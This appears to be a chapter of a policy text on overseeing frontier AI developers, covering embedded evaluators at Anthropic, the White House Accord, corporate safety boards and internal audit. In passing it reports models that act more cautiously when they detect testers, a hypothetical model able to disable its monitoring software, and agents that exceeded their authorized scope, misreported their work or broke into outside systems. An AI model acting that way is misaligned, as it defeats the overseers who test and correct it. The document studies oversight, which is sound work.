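A private auditor with deep access to several rival developers would hold secrets that each developer would like to have about the others. This is one reason to let a public body do the most sensitive work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, finance and medical software. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

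Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access. Private firms could examine governance and security, where they have experience from other industries, and run black-box tests under public supervision. A public body might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

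Their evidence shows how governments have divided the work, but not which division prevented the most harm. Governments may have taken charge of aviation audits because the public feared crashes, even if private auditors would have done as well. A government that wants a model released can also put pressure on a public tester's staff. The case for public testing is strongest for tests that require classified knowledge of weapons, which few private auditors could obtain.

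They also recommend that developers commit, before an audit, to specific actions for specific results. This addresses time inconsistency, because a developer that waits until it has the result can always find a reason why that particular result does not justify a delay.

### METR moves into Anthropic's offices

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to a much closer form of inspection by embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with continuing access to its models, staff and records. He wants them to report incidents, examine the training process as well as finished models, and verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and says they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic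 co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on X that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

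On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started receiving employee-like access. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The architecture could matter for safety, for example if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read.

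Anthropic plans three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier.
- The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, but Anthropic can redact parts of the report. They may challenge a redaction publicly, as long as they do not reveal what it covers.
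- METR is in the highest tier, with employee-like access and similar publication rights.

In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation include embedded evaluators. California was considering the idea too, and Jefferson Public Radio reported that the experts advising Governor Newsom on it were due to recommend that month whether to set standards for an adequate audit. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argued in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California would need better ways to evaluate what frontier developers tell it under SB 53, the state's 2025 AI safety law. Until the law requires them to give evaluators access, developers can withdraw it.

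### What METR could publish

Two reports that METR published on Anthropic on 5 November show how much a right to publish may achieve. They came from an earlier project, separate from the embedded team's work. For about 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

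METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work.

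The companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more awkward for Anthropic. METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also found that Anthropic's public report understated how much AI was speeding up research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of that report. Anthropic put the effect of AI on the speed of research at "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version, but added in the private one that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Outsiders would not have known about the difference without an evaluator who had read both versions.

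This is good evidence that METR can publish a conclusion Anthropic might prefer to avoid, but weaker evidence that METR could publish one that would cost the company a great deal of money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and some investors might have been pleased to hear that its research was speeding up, but they would be less pleased to hear that its next product was unsafe.

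The redactions also leave outsiders dependent on METR's judgement. If METR misread the evidence, no rival evaluator can see enough of it to find the mistake. A second group with the same access could check the work without making the redacted material public.

### When evaluators become colleagues

Embedded evaluators can learn things a company would never put in a document, but they may also come to like the people they inspect. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators with a desk and a badge will go to staff drinks on Fridays and make friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

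*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR staff to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but KSL notes that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its research and engineering. Anthropic's own standard is that an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and free use of the models comes close to operational dependence.

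In the earlier example, an auditor who saw only outputs found 30% of serious faults, while an embedded evaluator with deep access found 80%. Suppose the auditor reports everything it finds, but the embedded evaluator holds some faults back out of friendship or fear of losing access. The embedded evaluator still reports more faults than the auditor if it reports more than three in eight of those it finds. At exactly three in eight, the two report equally many, and a clean report from either leaves a 15% chance of a fault. But people who assume the embedded evaluator is candid will put that chance at 5%. Dependence can therefore do harm by making people too confident, even when the evaluator reports as many faults as a more distant one would.

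METR's November reports are evidence against the view that it cannot criticize Anthropic at all. Gyges's objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their report, and the regulator that employs them can usually order the bank to change its conduct. METR has no legal right to stay at Anthropic and no power to give it orders.

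The small number of auditors is also a problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. They will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, while large banks get teams of resident examiners who rotate. Rotation would also make friendships less of a problem, but a small non-profit has few people to rotate. A reasonable compromise might be to keep some staff in place and have their conclusions reviewed by colleagues who never work in the building.

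In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed an open letter asking for stronger protection than Anthropic later offered. They wanted full editorial control and equal access for several groups, and they wanted companies to choose evaluators who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of a United Nations scientific panel on AI.

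Anthropic's arrangement with METR meets the demand for access fairly well, except for the excluded categories. But Anthropic can redact most of the important evidence, so it has not given up full editorial control, and only METR is in the highest tier. The letter also lets the companies choose the evaluators.

### The White House Accord, layer by layer

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which makes outside assessment one of four layers of control. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page accord.

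| Layer | What each company promised | What the Accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking systems | Which results count as dangerous |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and problems get fixed | What happens if managers overrule the team |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Arrange independent assessments of the controls | Who counts as independent, what they may see and whether they may publish |
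| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems | How quickly it must act, and whether it must delay a launch |

The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls work "as intended", so it could report favourably on weak controls if the company intended them to do too little. A company could likewise pass the annual audit under the FRONTIER Act by following a weak framework.

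Nobody can enforce any of the four layers through the Accord itself. Trump called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review explains that it is not legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge.

Other laws might cover parts of it indirectly. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat this as deception. Investors could sue over a similar falsehood if it misled them about the value of their shares. California's SB 53 goes a little further, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company that wrote an outside audit into its framework could be fined for skipping it. But all of these laws depend on what the company chooses to claim or publish, so it could avoid most of the risk by describing its audits vaguely.

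The board committee is the only recipient with a stated duty to get problems fixed, and its members sit on the board of the company that wants to launch. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write standards, but for now they have no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until Congress does so, the Accord mostly lets critics cite a public promise if a company has no auditor.

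### A serious fault a week before launch

Suppose that a week before launch, an evaluator discovers that a new model can switch off the software meant to monitor it. The developer could fix the fault if it delayed the launch by a month.

An evaluator in Anthropic's lowest tier who found a fault would report it to the company and need its permission to tell anyone else. If the company refused, the public might never learn of the fault. METR could publish without permission, but only after the company had a chance to make redactions. If that took two weeks, the right to publish would be of little use in the last week. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow timely publication, private interviews with staff, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

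Under the Accord alone, the board committee should receive the report. The committee has no duty to meet before the launch or to inform the government, and the evaluator could speak publicly only if its contract allowed it to.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce would receive a licensed verifier's report as soon as the company did. The company would have 14 days to respond to recommended repairs, but it could launch the model after seven. If the verifier called the risk imminent and took the full 72 hours to refer the case, the Secretary of Commerce would have four days left to stop the launch.

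An evaluator could also break its contract and speak, but it would risk a lawsuit and lose its access, probably for good. SB 53 protects certain employees of developers when they report serious dangers, but an outside evaluator's employees may not qualify.

An evaluator who immediately publishes every detail of a fault might show attackers how to exploit it, and might also be wrong. The developer and the evaluator could therefore agree in advance on one sentence that the evaluator may publish at any time, such as "we have reported a serious fault that the company has not yet fixed". That sentence reveals no trade secret, so the developer would have no honest reason to redact it.

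The right to publish a warning could change the developer's decision even if the evaluator never used it. Suppose a month's delay would cost the developer 5 units. If the developer is sure the evaluator would publish, it will delay when it expects launching under a warning to cost more than 5. If it thinks the chance of publication is only one in four, that cost would have to exceed 20. The developer would be more likely to expect a warning if the agreement required the evaluator to publish one whenever a serious fault remained on launch day, because the evaluator could not then stay silent as a favour.

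### Models that recognize their testers

All of this assumes that the evaluator can find the fault. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models given the same tasks behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognized the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this recognition "is actually no longer visible" in newer models.

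An embedded evaluator who uses company hardware may look exactly like an employee to the model, so closer access could make this problem worse. Chiodo suggests examining what a model does when it does not think anyone is looking, such as by sampling its ordinary work. Steinhardt objects that such samples cannot reveal new problems before they happen. They would also be of little use for rare dangers, since a sample of a thousand conversations probably won't contain a fault that appears once in a million.

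Auditors also need a wide range of skills. Chiodo wants an audit team to have a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role that has no counterpart. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations that need an audit only to satisfy the law tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win the cooperation they need for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, who sponsored California's auditor bills, instead expects strong legal requirements to prevent tests that are only for show. Both could be right if the law specifies what an audit must examine but cannot make engineers volunteer what they know.

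Even deep access leaves uncertainty about the most important quantities. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, thezvi) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If the rate did double, audits would have to happen every six months instead of every year to cover the same amount of change each time.

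## Safety boards inside AI companies

An evaluator's finding usually goes first to people inside the company, and a launch stops only if someone there has the authority to stop it and uses it. A safety board is a committee, trust or board with formal authority over safety decisions in one company. The White House Accord calls for an independent board committee at each signatory, but the two best-known safety boards predate it. Anthropic has a trust that elects company directors, and OpenAI has a committee that can hold back a model's release. For comparison, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has paid since 2020 for an outside board that rules on individual posts.

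| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members | The existing trustees, after consulting the company | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | The Board selects them, and the trustees who manage its money appoint them |
| Who can dismiss them | Terms last one year, and the trustees vote on successors | The foundation's board | Those trustees, but not because of a ruling |
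| Who can rewrite its charter | A large enough majority of stockholders, even if the trustees object | The foundation's board, after notifying the attorneys general | Meta, the trustees and a majority of the Board, acting together |
| What it can block | Usually nothing directly, but it elects and removes directors | The release of a model | Meta's decision to remove or keep a post |
| What the company must tell it | Certain major changes, in advance | Whatever it tells its own directors | What the Board needs to decide a case |

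These are the formal rules, and they do not settle who would win a serious dispute.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to influence who those directors are. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors it could elect grew over time and as the company raised money.

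The Trust has five trustees, who own no Anthropic stock. The company chose the first five, but Anthropic says that trustees now choose their successors in consultation with it. Trustees serve one-year terms, compared with 14 years for a governor of the Federal Reserve. A trustee who displeased the other trustees could therefore lose her seat within a year, but the company could not remove her just by declining to renew her term.

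Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who chairs the Trust, is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. Those who left include Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took a government job in 2024. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had joined. Chris Stubbs joined in October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) comments that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Bernanke has run an institution that politicians want to influence, but he would have to rely on others to judge whether a model is dangerous.

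The Trust's power is also indirect. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trustees also cannot give orders to the directors they elect, because directors must use their own judgement. To stop a launch, the trustees would normally have to persuade those directors, or replace them and hope the new ones voted differently. This might work for a dispute that lasts months, but probably not for a fault that an evaluator finds a week before launch. The main exception is the Trust's power to withhold approval of certain risk reports under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

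Even the Trust's majority on the board lasted only briefly before the company went public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Trust-appointed directors gained a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. But another of the Trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the Trust had still not replaced him in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by other stockholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust therefore did not use its right to elect a majority during a summer in which Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems.

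A supermajority of stockholders can amend the Trust without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an explanation by a Yale professor and two lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The Trust's designers wanted a way to correct mistakes in an untried structure. But if that supermajority is easy to assemble, the trustees can act only as long as the stockholders tolerate it. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that the Trust Agreement could leave the trustees without practical power, even if nobody had intended this. In October, loops noted that Anthropic had not published the agreement or a separate voting agreement that might restrict which directors the Trust can choose.

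### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for investors, the Trust keeps its right to elect a majority of the board. The company also creates a new Class F share that gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders decide by majority how to use this share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so any four of them can control those votes.

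The Trust's majority may be weaker than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of Associated Press reporting, explains that the Trust elects three of the seven directors and other stockholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but can neither appoint nor remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the Trust's three directors would be outvoted four to three, and the Trust could not replace the seventh without the committee's consent.

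Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees agree. Employees receive another new class of shares, which lets them vote on a few matters. Needing their consent limits the founders, because many employees joined Anthropic out of concern about AI safety and might refuse to weaken the Trust. But most employees probably also own stock whose price would fall if the Trust stopped an important model. The company expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so even a 1% fall would cost its stockholders $15 billion.

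Once most of the founders have left and their special share has disappeared, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for investors to replace the directors quickly. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on. If the most dangerous decisions come in the next few years, however, the founders will make most of them.

The company's status as a public benefit corporation gives directors a legal defence if they put safety ahead of profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that an ordinary board could hardly refuse, even if its directors distrusted him, but a public benefit corporation could have considered other interests. However, the law lets directors balance those interests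 as they see fit and doesn't require them to stop an unsafe model. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

One clear advantage of a listing for outsiders is that a company can face lawsuits and SEC action if it misleads investors about its governance. Anthropic's filing also discloses that the board has a safety and risk committee. Its two members, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, both owe their seats to the Trust.

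### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff had no formal vote on its leadership in November 2023, but they strongly influenced who ran the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a business to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the business and could dismiss its chief executive without asking the investors.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chairman and resigned from the company that day.

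Investors immediately pressed for Altman's return. On Monday, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Their letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it, although he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

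Employees also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, investors had been preparing to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dispute put the sale in doubt. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat. The old board won some concessions. Altman had to accept an outside investigation and did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

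### Why the dismissal failed

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. It also criticized the directors for acting quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning the people they depended on, or giving Altman a chance to answer. OpenAI published only a summary of these findings, so outsiders cannot check the evidence.

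Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, gave a different account in 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She said they kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

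Her account and WilmerHale's conflict less than they first seem to, because a board that cannot trust what the chief executive says about safety has a safety problem even if no particular product worries it. But the accounts suggest different remedies. If the main mistake was poor preparation, a future board could collect evidence and explain itself better. Sutskever, who had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, gave this view some support in a 2025 deposition, where he said that an inexperienced board had rushed the process.

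However, better preparation might not have been enough. Warning Microsoft and the senior staff would have given Altman time to organize against the directors. Keeping their plan secret made it easier to dismiss him but much harder to persuade anyone afterwards. Even employees who believed the directors' complaints might have preferred to keep their colleagues, their shares and a chief executive they knew.

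The job offers from Microsoft also changed what the board could achieve. To see why, suppose a safety board in the halting example counts harm double. Releasing the unsafe model seems to it to cause harm of 60, while halting it causes a loss of 40, so a halt is worth 20. Now let r be the chance that the staff leave and release the same model at a rival. The halt then makes a difference only if they don't, so it is worth

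20(1 − r).

If halting the model would also destroy the company, and the board values the company's survival at 5, the board halts the model only if r is below 0.75. A stricter board would still halt it at a higher r, but no board gains anything by halting when r is 1.

OpenAI's directors may have faced a similar situation. If nearly everyone had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have continued the same work without a nonprofit board above them. In their letter, staff complained that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That might have been true if destroying the company had stopped the work, but it was much less plausible when the work could move to Microsoft.

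The reversal of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 shows that a board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive is not enough when the staff can leave together. It is weaker evidence about a right to delay a model's release, because employees had worked with Altman for years and a month's delay would probably not make hundreds of them resign. A delay would also be easier to defend if the board could point to a failed test. But directors who remember 2023 may still hesitate to order a delay that the chief executive strongly opposes.

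### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chairman. OpenAI said the committee would receive briefings on the safety tests of major models and could, together with the full board, delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

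The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors. The foundation also received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. The stake gives it money for charitable work but also a financial reason to oppose halts. A 10% fall in the company's value would have cost the foundation about $13 billion, whereas the Trust's shares in Anthropic have no financial value to the trustees.

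OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the restructuring, because they supervise charities in the states where it is incorporated and has its headquarters. They obtained several conditions:

- The committee belongs to the foundation, and can require safety measures or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chairman sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information.
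- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors, including the committee's chairman, who did not also sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The requirement to give notice makes it harder for OpenAI to break these promises quietly. In Jensen's model, delegation works better when it is hard to change, and OpenAI would now risk a public dispute with two attorneys general if it changed its arrangement. They can see whether the company has abolished the committee, even though they cannot easily judge whether a particular model is safe.

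The most obvious weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the restructuring took effect, all the foundation's directors except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If a committee halted an important model, its future would depend on people who were also responsible for the company's success. They would not need to dismiss anyone during the dispute, because they could choose more accommodating members later. Two independent directors are better than one, but they are still a small minority and can easily be outvoted.

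The rule that directors must ignore stockholders' interests is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance different interests. The rule helps when a release would profit the company and harm the public. But in the halting example, a director who cared only about humanity would still release the unsafe model, as the government does.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The committee had several occasions to act on OpenAI's models in 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI began releasing it two days later. At the end of the month, the company decided not to release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public.

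In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held the model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what work it had done, though it had improved at persisting with difficult tasks. Neither CBS News nor Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, mentions the committee.

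The committee may have played no part in the decision, it may have asked for the delay in private, or managers may have dropped the model because they expected the committee to object. The last possibility would be a success for the committee, because a committee with a credible power to halt a model should seldom need to use it. Lohmann's central banker likewise gives way before the government overrules him. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether everyone obeys a committee or everyone ignores it.

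Managers also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Businesses do not want an AI agent working on their computers to exceed its instructions, and OpenAI had just had two months of bad publicity about agents that did. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI can give up a planned release, but it provides very little evidence about whether the committee could block a release the company wanted.

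The break-in at Hugging Face and the September incident both happened before the models involved had been released, which raises another difficulty. The conditions from the attorneys general let the committee supervise development as well as release, and its power to require safety measures might extend to a training run. But the only halt the conditions explicitly mention is to a release. OpenAI presented the pauses that followed the incidents as decisions by the company.

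After each major launch, a company's safety committee could publish when it received the test results, whether it asked for changes, and whether the company made them. This wouldn't reveal how the model works, but after a few years outsiders would know whether the committee had ever objected.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has published its decisions since January 2021, so outsiders can see much more of what it does. Users and Meta can bring it disputes over whether a post should stay on Facebook or Instagram. Meta set up a trust in 2019 with $130 million to pay for the Board, and added $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot simply take this money back, so it has no quick way to punish an unwelcome ruling. The trustees can dismiss members for breaking the code of conduct, but not for their rulings.

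Under the Board's charter, its rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law. The trust agreement's wording is a little softer. In an amendment that the Oversight Board (2023) published, Meta and its platforms state that they "intend to follow" the Board's individual content decisions. Meta must respond to the Board's broader policy recommendations, normally within 60 days, but may reject them.

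This narrow remit helps to explain why Meta has accepted the rulings. Restoring or removing one post usually hurts Meta far less than the bad publicity from openly defying the Board probably would. A ruling that made Meta redesign the way it recommends posts could hurt it much more than that publicity, and Meta kept the right to refuse such a ruling. Delaying a frontier AI model could also cost a developer billions of dollars, so Meta's compliance on single posts is poor evidence that an AI company would obey a binding order to delay a launch.

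The Board's most famous case shows the limits of its influence. In May 2021 it upheld the suspension Facebook had imposed on Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that no company rule allowed an indefinite suspension. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. Facebook also declined to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions about the case. Later that year, after a newspaper revealed how a special programme protected famous users' posts, the Board complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about it.

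In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The Board criticized the company in April for making the changes hastily, but could not reverse them. Meta had excluded its most important decisions from the Board's binding authority.

An AI company could still copy several of these protections. OpenAI could give its committee several years of funding that the company can't take back, forbid the foundation from dismissing a member over a decision, and publish the reasons for each decision. Those changes would have little downside for the company unless it planned to pressure the committee.

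### An audit team that reports to the board

The Oversight Board struggled to get answers from Facebook, and Toner said that OpenAI's board had received inaccurate ones. Directors usually meet a few times a year and learn about the company mostly from its managers, who can leave out whatever might cause trouble. Directors can also get information from internal auditors, who work for the company but report directly to its board. Banks and listed companies have long employed them.

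*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) outlines a process in which a chief audit executive identifies the most serious risks and proposes a plan of audits, which the board approves. The auditors then examine records and systems, interview staff and report their findings to the board. Managers can dispute a finding but do not decide whether the board sees it.

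The audits can cover three levels:

| Level | What auditors check | How quickly the results go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal a model's real abilities and its safeguards work | Quickly |
| System | Whether the company protects its models, monitors their use and responds to incidents | More slowly |
| Governance | Who approves a release, who can override a safety rule, and how warnings reach the board | Slowest |

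Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a launch. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss most of a company's models. They recommend different schedules for different audits. Governance reviews are cheaper, stay useful for longer, and are directly relevant to safety boards. For example, an auditor could check whether OpenAI's committee saw the final test results before a launch or only a summary written by managers.

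An internal auditor can see more than an outside evaluator, and the company has less reason to worry about leaks. But she may own company stock and hope for promotion. A board can reduce the pressure on her by setting her pay and requiring its approval before anyone dismisses her. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, with an internal head and outside specialists. They propose this design without testing it, so the best evidence comes from other industries.

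The accounting scandal at WorldCom, an American telecoms company, shows why auditors' direct access to the board matters. In 2002, its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, found that the company had disguised about $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chairman of the board's audit committee instead, and within weeks the board dismissed the chief financial officer. But the false accounts already went back more than a year, so internal audit did not prevent the fraud. Cooper had accounting records that could settle the question, whereas an AI auditor might have only a worrying test result that managers could explain away.

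The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make somebody responsible for assessing how well they manage serious risks, and to report the results to the board or a similar body. The code doesn't require an internal audit team for this.

American directors can also face lawsuits if they fail to ask about safety. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, stockholders sued the company's directors. In 2021, a Delaware court let the case continue, partly because the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring airplane safety. Insurers later agreed to pay $237.5 million to settle the case. Once an auditor has warned the directors, they can no longer say that nobody told them. But these lawsuits compensate the company for its own losses, so they give directors less reason to ask about dangers that would mostly harm other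 people.

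## Who supervises the auditors and the independent bodies

A rule that stops a company or a president from dismissing an overseer also protects one who is careless, too cautious or simply wrong. In the halting example, a good overseer reduces the cost to society from 30 to 12. An overseer who halts every model, safe or not, raises it to 40. If z is the chance that a government appoints somebody that strict and cannot remove her, the expected cost is

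12(1 − z) + 40z = 12 + 28z,

which stays below 30 until z reaches about 0.64. With these numbers, delegation is worth a considerable risk of a bad appointment. An overseer who approves every model seems to do no damage, since the cost is 30 with or without her. But if hospitals and banks trust her approval and adopt an unsafe model sooner, the harm will be greater than if nobody had checked it.

### Capture and drift

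The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Each company has a lot at stake in a ruling and each member of the public only a little, so the companies try harder to influence it. A captured AI overseer could still be strict, because large developers might welcome rules that only they could afford to follow. Unequal treatment is therefore a better sign of capture by industry than leniency. If two models have similar test results, for example, the overseer might approve only the one whose developer hires the overseer's former staff.

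Firms can gain this influence by offering jobs to an overseer's staff. KPMG, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms, hired people from the US audit regulator and used confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $50 million over this and cheating on staff training tests. An AI developer that learned an overseer's private tests in the same way could train its model to pass them.

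An overseer may instead defer to a small professional circle. The people who test frontier models often know one another and know researchers at the developers, as METR has disclosed about its own staff. Members of such a circle can be sincere, and even hostile to the industry, yet still all worry about the same few dangers and trust the same tests. One sign of this is that everyone in the circle accepts a finding, while specialists from other fields, such as hospital safety or banking security, disagree after seeing the same evidence. The circle may still be right, so disagreement is only a reason to look more closely.

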